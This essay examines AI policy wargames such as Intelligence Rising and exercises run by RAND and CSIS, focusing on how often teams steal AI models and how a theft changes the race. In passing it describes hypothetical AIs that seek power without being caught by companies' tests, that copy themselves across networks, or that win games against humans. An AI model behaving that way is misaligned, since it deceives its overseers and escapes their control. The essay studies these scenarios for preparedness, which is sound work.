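Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. These add up to more than 43 because some games had more than one facilitator. In the study's list, 33 games have a single facilitator and only one, a session for an AI company in Britain in May 2023, has all three. None of them facilitated half of the games, so any statement about all 43 has to combine what three people remember.

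The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games and led the process of collecting these memories. He gave each facilitator a document containing only their own post-game notes. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitators could also reread a report they had written for the client. Each of them then listed, alone, their answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. Saeri then led a joint session in which the three facilitators sorted all the answers into clusters on a shared online board, named the clusters and added further observations as they talked.

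The three facilitators wrote their lists separately, which kept one person's recollections from influencing the others'. But they had been exchanging lessons from their games for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. They also don't report how many lists included theft, so it's unclear whether all three remembered it as common or one raised it and the others agreed.

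Some of the memories were old. The journal received the article in September 2024, when the earliest games were four years old, and 28 of the 43 had taken place in 2022 or before. People are also more likely to remember a theft that upset the last turn of a game than a failed hack in the first round or a whole game without a theft. This probably makes theft seem more common than it was.

Facilitators resolve every secret action, so they know about thefts that most players never hear of, and their impressions are better evidence than any player's. They found it harder to follow the overall picture in online games, where players talked in several video calls at once and sent one another private messages. The study combines online and in-person games but leaves out those that used a "policy tree", a set of rules on AI regulation that the designers introduced in 2023.

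### What does "in all games" mean?

The facilitators may mean that theft happened in all 43 games, or that it was among the most common events across the games as a whole, in which case some games could have had no theft. For example, if most kinds of event occurred in about a third of games, as Chinese invasions of Taiwan did in the more recent ones, theft in only 25 of the 43 games would still make it one of the most common.

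"Common" could also refer to the total number of thefts. If 20 games had three thefts each and the other 23 had none, theft might well be the most frequent event overall but not occur in more than half the games.

The facilitators' wording elsewhere slightly favours the looser meaning. They write that at least one team championed AI safety "in almost every game" and that teams were deceptive "in most games", but they don't describe theft in this way. The sentence about theft also comes from their answers about how their own views had changed. In their table of recurring behaviour, they call the use of cyber power for espionage "broad" without estimating how many games it appeared in.

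The journal version didn't clarify this. In the 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the sentence twice, in an opening summary and in the main text. The summary also called cyberwarfare "generally widespread, especially for espionage". For the 2025 article in *Futures*, they dropped the summary, kept the sentence in the main text word for word and added no counts. The appendix lists each game's date, location, facilitators and client type, and whether the client paid, but not what happened in the game.

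The sentence is also hard to interpret because it covers two kinds of theft that may differ a lot in frequency. *AI 2027* describes Chinese spies constantly stealing OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets on a small scale. Stealing the weights is a much bigger operation, which the spies think they could manage perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. If play in Intelligence Rising followed the same pattern, theft overall could be very common even if theft of a finished model was rare. The facilitators may not be able to separate the two, since they treat stolen research secrets as the game's counterpart to model weights.

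They also don't separate attempts from successes. A fair number of attempts must have worked, since "exfiltration" and "theft" suggest that the thief got something, and the facilitators add that such moves frequently caught players off guard late in the game. Nobody has reported how many attempts failed.

Even if every game included a theft, stealing might still be an unusual choice. Each of the four teams can take one secret action per round, for a total of up to 16 in a four-round game and 24 in a six-round game. A single theft would be only 4% to 6% of that total.

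A fairly modest inclination to steal is also enough to produce an attempt in nearly every game. In a four-round game, four rival teams taking one secret action each per round would take 16 in total. If each action had a 20% chance of being an attempted theft, independently of the others, 97% of games would include at least one attempt. With a 10% chance, 81% would. The 20% and 10% figures are invented, but they illustrate why theft in almost every game needn't mean that players were obsessed with stealing.

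### The unpublished forms

Some of the games have better records than people's memories. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game with the date and place, the group, any changes to the format, and the key events in the early, middle, late and final stages. Facilitators also ranked the presence of eleven themes in the game. One theme was espionage and cyber operations, and others included military action or threats, agreements between states or companies, and competition for researchers.

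They completed 17 forms, which cover 40% of the games. Saeri used these notes to refresh their memories. Neither version of the study includes the rankings, the accounts of events or any tally drawn from them.

The rankings would be a poor measure of how often theft happens, because espionage could rank first in a quiet game with a single hack and fifth in a violent game with several. The theme also covers more than theft, since a cyber operation might only watch a rival or sabotage its research. The accounts of events are more promising because someone could count the thefts in them. That count would be a minimum, because a facilitator writing down key events might leave out a failed hack.

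Suppose someone did this and found a theft in all 17 games. If the games were a random sample, that would be strong evidence that most games include a theft. If the true share of games with a theft were 84%, the chance of finding one in all 17 would be about 5% (0.84¹⁷), and a lower share would make that chance smaller. The true share would therefore very likely be above 84%. If only 15 of the 17 games had a theft, the same method would put the true share above about 67%.

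That calculation treats the 17 games as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar games. The result would be a little stronger for the 43 games alone, because 17 is a large part of 43. If six of the 43 had no theft, a random choice of 17 would miss all six less than 4% of the time. If five had no theft, it would miss all five about 7% of the time. Finding a theft in all 17 would therefore suggest that theft happened in at least 38 of the 43 games, or 88%.

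The 17 games are not a random sample of the 43. Facilitators could skip the form, and they may have been more willing to fill it in after an exciting game. If exciting games also have more thefts, the forms would exaggerate how common theft is. A theft in all 17 would therefore prove only that theft happened in at least 40% of the 43 games, since the other 26 might have had none.

### The AI Futures Project's games

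Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in writing *AI 2027*, but no count of the thefts in them appears to be public.

AI 2027 includes China's plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, but that doesn't show how often players stole a model in the exercises. The story is also based on trends in AI, earlier forecasts and comments from more than 100 people, so a reader can't tell whether the idea of the theft came from players. Even if it did, players could have stolen a model in two of the exercises or in twenty.

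Some players have published accounts of the AI Futures Project's games. Two of these accounts discuss AI persuasion and power struggles over American AI projects, but neither describes a team stealing a model. One is by a player who took part in two variants. In one variant, an American government that took the dangers of AI very seriously led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and capable government but had too little leverage to make the United States stop, and the AIs won. The other account is by someone who played OpenAI's chief executive in a game at a conference.

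This is only weak evidence that no one did. A player may never learn of a rival's secret moves. People who write about a game also tend to mention what surprised them, and a theft might not surprise someone who already expects China to steal American models. It would be even less worth mentioning in a version of the exercise that began with the weights already stolen. Players may also leave out details to protect confidentiality, and one of the two wouldn't reveal their own role or who else took part.

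If there really was no theft, the scenarios may explain why. In the game with the American-led pause, China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits, so it had less need to steal. The game with the worried Chinese government began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Neither game would be a good guide to how often players steal in an ordinary race.

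A player's failure to mention a theft is stronger evidence that none happened if the player would probably have mentioned one. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that a game included a theft, but the player's account doesn't mention one. The reader's confidence should fall only to 67% if the player would have mentioned a theft half the time, but to 29% if the player would have mentioned it nine times out of ten. Only someone writing a fairly complete record of the game would mention thefts that reliably, and these players were mostly writing down what they had learned.

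### What a usable count would record

A count of thefts should include failed attempts, because attempts show how often players choose to steal. Successes should also be counted separately. If players attempted 40 thefts and 10 succeeded, counting only the successes would miss 30 of the times they chose to steal.

The count should also record whether the victim detected each attempt, to show whether the victim had a chance to respond. Recording the turn would show whether teams steal throughout the game or mainly near the end. Each entry should specify whether the thief took model weights, a research method, or data, or only saw the rival's progress. An entry might read "round 3, China hacks Alphabet, succeeds, undetected, copies a training method". Scripted thefts would need a separate list.

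The totals also need a baseline, and the number of secret actions would be better than the number of games because a six-round game gives players 50% more chances to steal than a four-round game. Facilitators would need to record every secret action, including those unrelated to theft.

This would add little work, because the facilitator already has to settle most of it to resolve a hack. For past games, two people could read the 17 existing accounts separately, mark every theft and compare their results. That would give a minimum number of thefts for those games.

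## What does a successful theft do to the race?

In Intelligence Rising, a theft usually matters more the later it happens. Early in the game, a stolen research result helps the thief catch up, but the victim has several turns to pull ahead again. Near the end, a single theft can give a second bloc the technology for RTAI when hardly anyone has time to respond.

### Early and late thefts

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, teams widely use their cyber power in the first few turns to steal intellectual property and sabotage research. An early theft mostly copies research from one team to another. If China copies an advance from Alphabet in the first round, its researchers can start on whatever that advance unlocks in the technology tree instead of repeating Alphabet's work. Alphabet still has the advance and the researchers who produced it, along with six to ten years of game time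 to improve its security, hide its next project or steal something back.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the assumptions about China in *AI 2027*, describes the real industry in much the same way. Companies constantly pick up one another's algorithmic secrets, sometimes by spying but also by reading papers, questioning one another's models and hiring away researchers. According to the essay, this is why the big American and Chinese companies are all within about a year of one another. When companies already learn this much from their rivals, one more early theft doesn't change the race much.

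Teams have built up far more cyber power by the late game, and the facilitators found that its use was often decisive, usually because a team with better hackers copied another team's research secrets. This happens most easily when one bloc leads in cyber power and the other in AI research. The bloc with weaker research doesn't have to keep up throughout the game, because one successful theft is enough once the leader is close to RTAI. Victims often didn't expect this, and they discovered near the end that a whole game's successful work might count for nothing because they hadn't secured their systems.

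Hacking can also end a game before anyone reaches RTAI by giving one side a decisive advantage, but this didn't happen often. This may be partly because a team has to hold its three-point lead for a full turn, which gives the others a chance to respond if they know about it.

### When allies pool their defences

A bloc that expects an attack can use an action to pool the cyber power of its government and companies. Some blocs did this and lost their secrets anyway. The attacker may still have a higher score than the combined defenders, or may roll well.

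Pooling also has to happen at the right time, so the defenders have to guess when the attack will come and give up an action to prepare for it. On the last turn, they may want that action for a treaty or for safety research. American teams have a further difficulty, because a company may be hiding projects from the government offering to protect it.

Pooling may still be a good move. The facilitators don't report how often pooled defences held. In the invented dice example above, pooling cut the chance of a successful attack from 72% to 42%. That is well worth an action, but it would still leave facilitators with many failed defences to remember.

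### After a theft on the final turn

If a theft succeeds when the facilitator resolves the final turn, a bloc that expected to be the only one with RTAI immediately has a rival with the same technology. The players have only the closing minutes to deal with it.

Sometimes no team responds. Both blocs go ahead and deploy, and each rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe.

In other games, the blocs attack each other's computer systems or use military force. The former leader may want to stop the thief from deploying. The thief also has less reason to hold back after the theft, because it can wreck the leader's project without destroying the only copy of the technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that military conflict never improved an endgame and that in a few games it went as far as nuclear weapons, but they don't say whether a theft came first in those games.

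A theft can also lead to negotiations. Before the theft, a leader about to win had little reason to bargain, but now it needs the thief to hold off too. The blocs could agree to wait, or to deploy only the safer of the two systems. But players who negotiate this late usually fail to find terms that both states can accept. When they do draft an agreement in a hurry, someone often breaks it, and the game still ends in hacking or fighting.

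The facilitators give no figures for how often each of these happened. Such figures would be useful because the danger a theft adds depends heavily on whether both blocs then deploy.

### The safety rolls

Each team that deploys RTAI rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system causes a bad outcome for everyone. In an invented example, the leader's system has an 80% chance of being safe and the thief's has a 50% chance. If only the leader deploys, the chance of a good outcome is 80%. If both deploy, both systems have to be safe, and the chance falls to 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

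The players' reactions to the theft can raise or lower the chance of a good outcome. If the leader learns of the theft and skips its last safety checks to deploy first, its own chance of deploying safely might drop to 60%, which would lower the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 30%. If the blocs negotiate instead, and one time in four they agree that only the leader will deploy, the chance of a good outcome rises to 50%.

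The thief's system is less safe in this example because the thief has had less time to work on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give several reasons why teams reach the endgame with unequal safety research. Teams keep some safety research secret because publishing it could reveal how to build the AI. They may also ignore public research, or lack the skill or time to adapt it to a different system. A team that stole its model on the last turn would have almost no time to adapt it.

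The thief isn't always the more careless side, however. Players running China tend to give safe AI a high priority, and the facilitators found that players generally portrayed companies as less responsible than either government. Even a very careful thief slightly lowers the chance of a good outcome if the leader also deploys, because there is one more system that could fail. If the thief's system had a 95% chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome would fall from 80% to 76%.

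A theft could improve the odds of a good outcome if the thief was about to deploy a less safe system of its own. This could happen because more than one team often reaches RTAI on the final turn. Suppose a second team is going to deploy its own system, which has a 50% chance of being safe. Without a theft, the chance of a good outcome is 40%. If the team steals the leader's better-tested model and deploys that instead, the chance that its deployment is safe might rise to 70%, and the chance of a good outcome would rise to 56%.

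All of these calculations treat the safety of the two systems as independent. But a thief may copy the leader's safety work along with the model, which makes the two systems more likely to be both safe or both unsafe. The result then depends on how likely the thief's copy is to be safe if the leader's system is safe. The leader's own chance of being safe stays at 80% in this table.

| Chance that the copy is safe if the leader's system is | Chance that both are safe |
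|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 40% |
| 62.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the copy is safe whenever the original is, so the theft adds no danger. Correlation between the two outcomes isn't enough to produce this result. If the thief's system still has only a 50% chance of being safe, both systems can be safe at most 50% of the time, and only if the thief's is never safe when the leader's is unsafe. That figure can rise only if the copied work makes the thief's system safer.

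A theft might not give the thief the full benefit of the leader's safety work. A thief who takes only the weights gets the behaviour that the leader trained into the model, but not the leader's monitoring tools or the staff who know the model's weaknesses. The thief may also retrain the model for its own purposes and undo some of the safety training.

The thief would also copy any hidden flaws. In one AI Futures Project game, American companies tested their AI mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, so they did not discover that it was seeking power. A thief who copied that model and trusted the test results would have made the same mistake. The stolen copy would have added less danger than an independently built system, but only because the original was already unsafe.

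Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators of Intelligence Rising differed somewhat in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe. One facilitator might therefore give a team that stole a system credit for the leader's safety research, while another would not.

### Spying that leads to an attack

A hack can upset the race even if the intruder copies nothing. The attacks by "bad losers" described earlier happened in quite a few games, and spying was one way the attackers found out about the leader's project. No one has a reason to attack a project that stays secret, but once spies report that a rival is about to deploy RTAI, the bloc in second place has to decide whether it can accept the result.

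Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect that bloc to feel justified in attacking. Unless a treaty protects its independence, it may see the rival's AI as a threat to its existence. They often saw a state that was behind undo strong safety work by starting a conflict to stop its adversary from dominating the world and making its values permanent.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this with the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own. If superintelligence gives its owner a similar advantage, the first country to get it has a reason to use it at once, and the country that expects to be second has a reason to prevent that. If America were three months ahead, China might consider missile strikes on American data centres.

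By this reasoning, a successful theft could make the thief less likely to attack, because it no longer expects to come second. The victim might become more likely to attack, because it has just lost its lead.

What the spies learn about safety can also affect whether a state attacks. States sometimes attacked because the other country's leading company was taking too little care over safety, particularly when the attacking state took AI safety more seriously than the company's own government did. China was more likely to do this when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety to beat each other. So a spy who found a serious safety programme might make an attack less likely.

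RAND examined a similar discovery in its Two Moonshots scenario, which it ran six times. The players, who were advising the US president, learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on building artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Players who were more worried about falling behind wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Players also often proposed steps at home, such as more investment and looser energy rules.

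These players were in a much easier position than a losing bloc on the last turn of Intelligence Rising. They had about a year, and in the second turn an American company announced that it had reached what it considered artificial general intelligence. The exercise shows that discovering a rival's project doesn't automatically lead to an attack, but not what the same people would have done with a few days left and no comparable project of their own.

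### Does theft cause the bad endings?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that using cyber power late in the game makes a globally bad outcome more likely. Part of this follows from the rules. If a theft lets a second team deploy, the facilitator has to make a second safety roll, which adds another way to lose.

The rest of the claim is harder to check, because the facilitators haven't published how many games with a late theft ended badly, or how many without one did. Even those counts could mislead, since players may steal because the race is already tense. Suppose there are 40 games, half tense and half calm, and that tense games end badly 75% of the time and calm games 25% of the time, whether or not anyone steals. If late thefts happen in 16 of the tense games and 4 of the calm ones, games with a theft will end badly 65% of the time and the others 35% of the time, even though theft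 had no effect.

Evidence suggests that a race can make people reckless even without theft. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous participants ran rival companies for at least five rounds, and ten on average. They could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had taken the most development steps by the end won. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development. Players of Intelligence Rising who fall behind may likewise become more willing both to steal and to cut corners on safety. If so, falling behind would be a cause of both the theft and the bad ending.

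RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a related result using mathematics instead of players. Its simplest model is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Each therefore sabotages the other, although both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated. The payoffs create this hostility, so it doesn't depend on the theft of an AI model.

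Other events in the game can also raise tension. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. If a new president abandons an agreement with China and China then steals a model, the election may have contributed more to the bad ending than the theft.

However, the facilitators saw games change direction immediately after a theft in the final turn. This is better evidence of causation than comparing different games, because the players, scores and history were the same just before and after the theft. It shows that a theft can cause a crisis, though a race that tense might have had one anyway.

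Facilitators could use the dice rolls to test this. Two teams might attempt the same theft in equally tense games, with the same cyber scores on both sides, and one might succeed only because it rolled better. If the games where the theft succeeded ended badly more often, tension couldn't explain the difference. Facilitators would have to record each late attempt, the odds they gave it, whether it worked and how the game ended. They would also need many attempts, because the safety rolls depend on luck too. The test would measure the effect of success, but a failed attempt could also do damage if the victim noticed it.

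### Hidden hackers and visible armies

The facilitators observed that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a build-up of military force, perhaps because it is easier to hide. A team that sees a rival building up its military has several turns to arm itself, find allies or propose a treaty, but it may not learn of a rival's cyber power until the rival has stolen its model.

A secret build-up can't frighten rivals until they suspect it, so most of the damage must come then or when the team uses its new power. Players are also more willing to hack than to use force, so a team with strong hackers will probably use them, while a team with a large army may never use it. That could make cyber power more destabilising than military power even if every team could see everyone else's score.

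The comparison has limits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a large gap in either kind of power between the American and Chinese sides was destabilising and made safe deployment of RTAI less likely. An army can also do far more harm than a theft if a team uses it, so a visible build-up may lead to fewer but worse crises.

Making every team's cyber score and cyber spending public in some games but not in others could test the secrecy explanation. If secrecy is the main problem, the games with public scores should have fewer late crises. The difference should be smaller if players simply find hacking more acceptable.

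### What a thief still lacks

Theft looks less powerful in the AI Futures Project's work than in Intelligence Rising. In *AI 2027*, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished models but stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, a gap the AI Futures Project attributes to computing power. It assumes that China gathers about 10% of the world's AI computing power into a single national project, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The American project can therefore run 1.5 to 2 times as many copies of the same model.

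Even a stolen AI that can do research has limited value to a thief without enough chips, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, would make AI progress only 25 times faster. That is still an enormous speed-up, but both sides would have the AI, and the side with more chips could run more copies of it and more experiments.

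This argument comes from a forecast whose authors chose its assumptions. They point out that China would be in a strong position if the crucial period came in the 2030s, when it might be making many more of its own chips. The stolen models would then be worth more to China.

Timing partly explains the difference from Intelligence Rising. A team that steals RTAI on the last turn can deploy it before the game ends, and the standard rules don't check separately whether it has the chips. In *AI 2027*, the story continues after the theft, so the owner has time to use its larger supply of computing power. But a thief that can't overtake the owner could still deploy an unsafe system, so a shortage of chips reduces its chance of winning more than it reduces the danger.

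The AI Futures Project game "Optimal China" shows how weak a country's position can be when it is short of computing power. In the game, China's government would not accept either a serious risk of human extinction or American dominance, and it had only about nine months before superintelligence. The other players acted roughly as they expected the real companies and governments to act.

China wanted the United States to agree to a pause, but had very little to offer in return. Even if China did better safety work than the Americans and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it would still be in a difficult position unless the American government or the leading company was worried about an AI takeover. The AIs won that game easily. In the game with the American-led pause, the United States had a much stronger bargaining position, because it would probably win the race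 if China refused a deal.

Stealing the leading American model would have solved only part of China's problem. China could have studied the copy and perhaps found evidence of the power-seeking that the American tests had missed, which it could then have shown to Washington. It could also have threatened to deploy the copy, but that would have added to the danger it was trying to prevent. The original would still have been running in America, and at one stage of the game a single AI had nearly half of the world's computing power.

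It was only one game, and a different team might have done better. One person involved thought China could have been bolder and pushed harder for a deal early on.

The balance of computing power can also change during a game. In "Optimal China", the missile strikes on data centres mentioned earlier made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because each month's production was a larger share of the remaining computing power. After strikes like these, a country with a stolen model and access to new chips could catch up much faster than before.

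## What do governments do in exercises that start from a hack or a spreading model?

Players in a crisis exercise spend the whole session responding, whereas players in an open game have only a few minutes to respond if a theft succeeds late. Crisis exercises usually start with a cyberattack or the misuse of a model, not with stolen weights. But their players have run into problems that a theft would also cause, such as not knowing whom to blame or how to control a model that anyone can copy.

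### Whom do the players blame?

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario shows how much a government's response depends on who it thinks attacked. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who acted as the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, 11 of them in the same run, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

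In the first turn, an unknown attacker has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. In every run, the players discussed who was most likely responsible, because each suspect called for a different response.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
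| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to help secure the world's networks.

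How sure the advisers need to be that China was the attacker depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, for illustration, that mobilising against China by mistake would do three times as much harm as failing to mobilise when China was the attacker. The advisers should mobilise only if they are more than 75% sure. The players also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. If the risk of a second attack made the two mistakes equally harmful, the advisers would need to be only just over 50% sure.

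The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected systems at short notice, because it would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad.

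In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. Players in all four runs wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They agreed they would need to work with China, and wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. If a committee had blamed China in the first turn, it might have spent the week antagonising a government whose help it now needed.

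Nobody steals a model in this scenario. The closest the players came was wanting to capture copies of the rogue AI for experts to study. They also wanted a way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

A theft would make the agents harder to trace, though the players didn't have to deal with this. If a thief copied an American company's model and used it to launch the agents, investigators who traced them to that company would have found the victim of the theft. They would still have to work out whether the model had been stolen and by whom. If the company had never noticed the theft, it might sincerely deny it.

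Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs and don't report how many players favoured each response. The four runs are good evidence that people in these roles disagree about blame, but they don't show which response a real committee would choose.

### When anyone can download an equivalent model

In the European exercises that RAND reported in July 2026, the players know which model the attackers are using but lose the means to control the danger. RAND's European branch developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They held one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members in each.

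In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so it has some influence over the company. For example, it can press the developer to restrict access to the model, or it can make funding conditional on sharing information about the model.

The same support makes it awkward for ministers to act, because they would have to admit that their oversight had failed and would damage a company they had treated as a national asset. They also have no reliable way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they depend on the developer's account of its risks.

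The second turn introduces a competing model that is just as capable, has few safeguards and is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer is now of little use, because criminals who lose access to FlowGPT can switch to the other model. That model's developer can't cut them off either, since they can run the downloaded copy on their own computers.

A stolen model would probably cause the same problem if the thief published it. This is an inference, since RAND's summary of the exercises mentions neither a stolen model nor espionage. The government loses its influence because criminals no longer need the first developer's permission to use a model of that quality. A leaked copy of FlowGPT would serve them as well as a competitor's model.

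The leaked copy might come with more safeguards than the competitor's model, but they probably wouldn't last. The European think tank CFG points out that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards with very little effort. Thousands of altered open-weight models that lack safeguards are already in circulation.

The government would be slightly better off after a leak than it was in RAND's second turn, because FlowGPT's developer would know the stolen model's weaknesses and could help defend against it, whereas a foreign competitor might refuse to help.

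A thief might also keep the model private, and a government that stole it to catch up in a race would have good reason to. Criminals would then still depend on FlowGPT, so pressure on its developer would still work against them, though not against the thief.

Once a copy of a model is out, the government may still be able to act against the computers that run it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) considers an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. To stop it, a government would need to know who would detect it, which agency was in charge, and whether the law allowed officials to access the computing provider and order a shutdown. The same powers would work against a stolen model in a domestic data centre, but not against one running on a foreign government's own machines.

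Players in another RAND scenario debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Restricting a model does much less good if an equivalent is freely available, and the government then has to rely more on finding the people who misuse it. The participants also proposed better counterintelligence, which could help prevent theft by foreign spies.

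The European officials spent some time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries, though after a theft one of those adversaries might be the thief.

### What did the AI agent playing Beijing attack?

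CSIS held its exercise in a single session on 21 July 2026. Members and staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China played the US government. Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China. The scenario is set in the summer of 2027, when China uses a huge military exercise to cut off Taiwan, and the US players have to protect the transport networks that American forces would need.

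Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional transport targets, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved newer weaknesses, including stolen login details and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent.

These rules favour an attacker who can see where the defender is weak. Suppose each side has 20 tokens to spread across ten targets. If the defender puts two on every target, the attacker can win four targets by putting five on each. If the defender puts five on each of four targets, the attacker can win the other six with three tokens each.

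Red Kraken shifted towards whatever the Americans had left exposed. It started with the ports, then added the software and computer services that connect shippers, port terminals and government customers, and then turned to logistics tools that the Americans hadn't defended. CSIS takes this as a sign of how an adaptive opponent would behave, but the scoring rewards any attacker that does this.

CSIS reports no theft of a model, but in the third move the agent targeted training data and API keys, which are codes that let one program use another's services. Either could be worth stealing, though the agent's aim was to corrupt decisions about transport.

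There is some evidence of pre-positioning, in which hackers enter a system early and keep their access for later. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) mentions simulated Chinese attacks that seemed designed to preserve access. It compares the scenario to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that American officials say has spent years getting into American infrastructure. But the organisers briefed reporters before play began and asked them to leave during the session, so the reported attacks may have been part of the scenario rather than moves the agent chose. CSIS concludes that Beijing could combine lasting access with disruption, but doesn't identify a move in which Red Kraken gained access and held it in reserve.

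Before the reporters left, Representative Michael McCaul warned of the destruction that Anthropic's Mythos model could cause in the wrong hands. The published accounts don't indicate that the players had to deal with that possibility.

### Acting on unconfirmed intelligence

In a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025, players couldn't be sure what had happened or who was responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes this single session. Players represented American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's.

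The players first received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of an AI system. Later reports added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence. The players had to decide how far to trust the reports and how strongly to react before they could confirm them.

The institute doesn't report what each team decided. It concludes that current ways of handling a crisis may not suit threats this fast and ambiguous. One participant, Peter Huang, said no plan existed for any of these events and it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all.

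The institute doesn't mention a stolen model or specify what the foreign interference was. In a real case, a government might struggle to tell a theft from an escape. Large files leaving a company's network could mean that a spy was copying the model or that the model was copying itself. The government might want to confront a foreign country over a theft, but ask for its help with an escape.

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players had to judge whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic and whether the American company had built what it claimed. They also disagreed about how much time they had to respond, partly because they defined artificial general intelligence differently. The more aggressive responses would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

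Players also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. This could speed up American research but would give spies another reason to break into those companies.

### What can a scripted crisis add?

Crisis exercises give players time to explain what they would need to know before acting. In Intelligence Rising, a victim's response may be one action and a dice roll, whereas players in RAND's sessions spent two hours discussing who was to blame, whether they had the means to shut systems down and whether to call Beijing. Many of RAND's players were also closer to positions of power than the students and AI specialists who play most open games.

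Because the organisers choose the attack, these exercises can't show how often governments would steal a model or how likely the scripted attack is. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) argues that news coverage of AI companies' own crisis rehearsals wrongly treats the scenario itself as evidence of a threat. Girven, a member of RAND's team, says the goal of its 52 runs of nine scenarios is preparedness rather than prediction.

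Most of these exercises cannot test whether a response would work. In Robot Insurgency, players face the same rogue agents in the second turn however wise or disastrous their recommendations were in the first. Red Kraken did adapt to the Americans' choices, but only within a contest over tokens.

Plans based on these scenarios may also be poorly suited to a theft. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain had ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk for years but had not prepared for people without symptoms to spread COVID-19. The crisis exercises begin with a visible attack or an intelligence warning, which gives officials a reason to meet. If a thief copies a model and keeps quiet, everything may keep working as before, and officials might not meet at all.

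## What lessons did facilitators draw, and do they follow?

After 43 games, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising concluded that AI companies should secure their systems early, because late thefts had ruined many teams' plans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also think that a theft could set off a war, that companies close to radically transformative AI (RTAI) need rigorous audits, and that rival states should promise to respect one another's independence. The games give the most support to the first lesson and the least to the claim about war.

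Their article ends with formal recommendations, which do not include securing model weights. The facilitators urge companies and states to coordinate on safety. They also ask governments to consider regulating before anyone has proof of harm, and to plan in case they need to nationalise AI companies. The recommendation most relevant to theft is to treat algorithms and chips as almost a matter of national security. The facilitators' warning about theft appears instead in a passage on how their own views had changed.

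### Secure systems early

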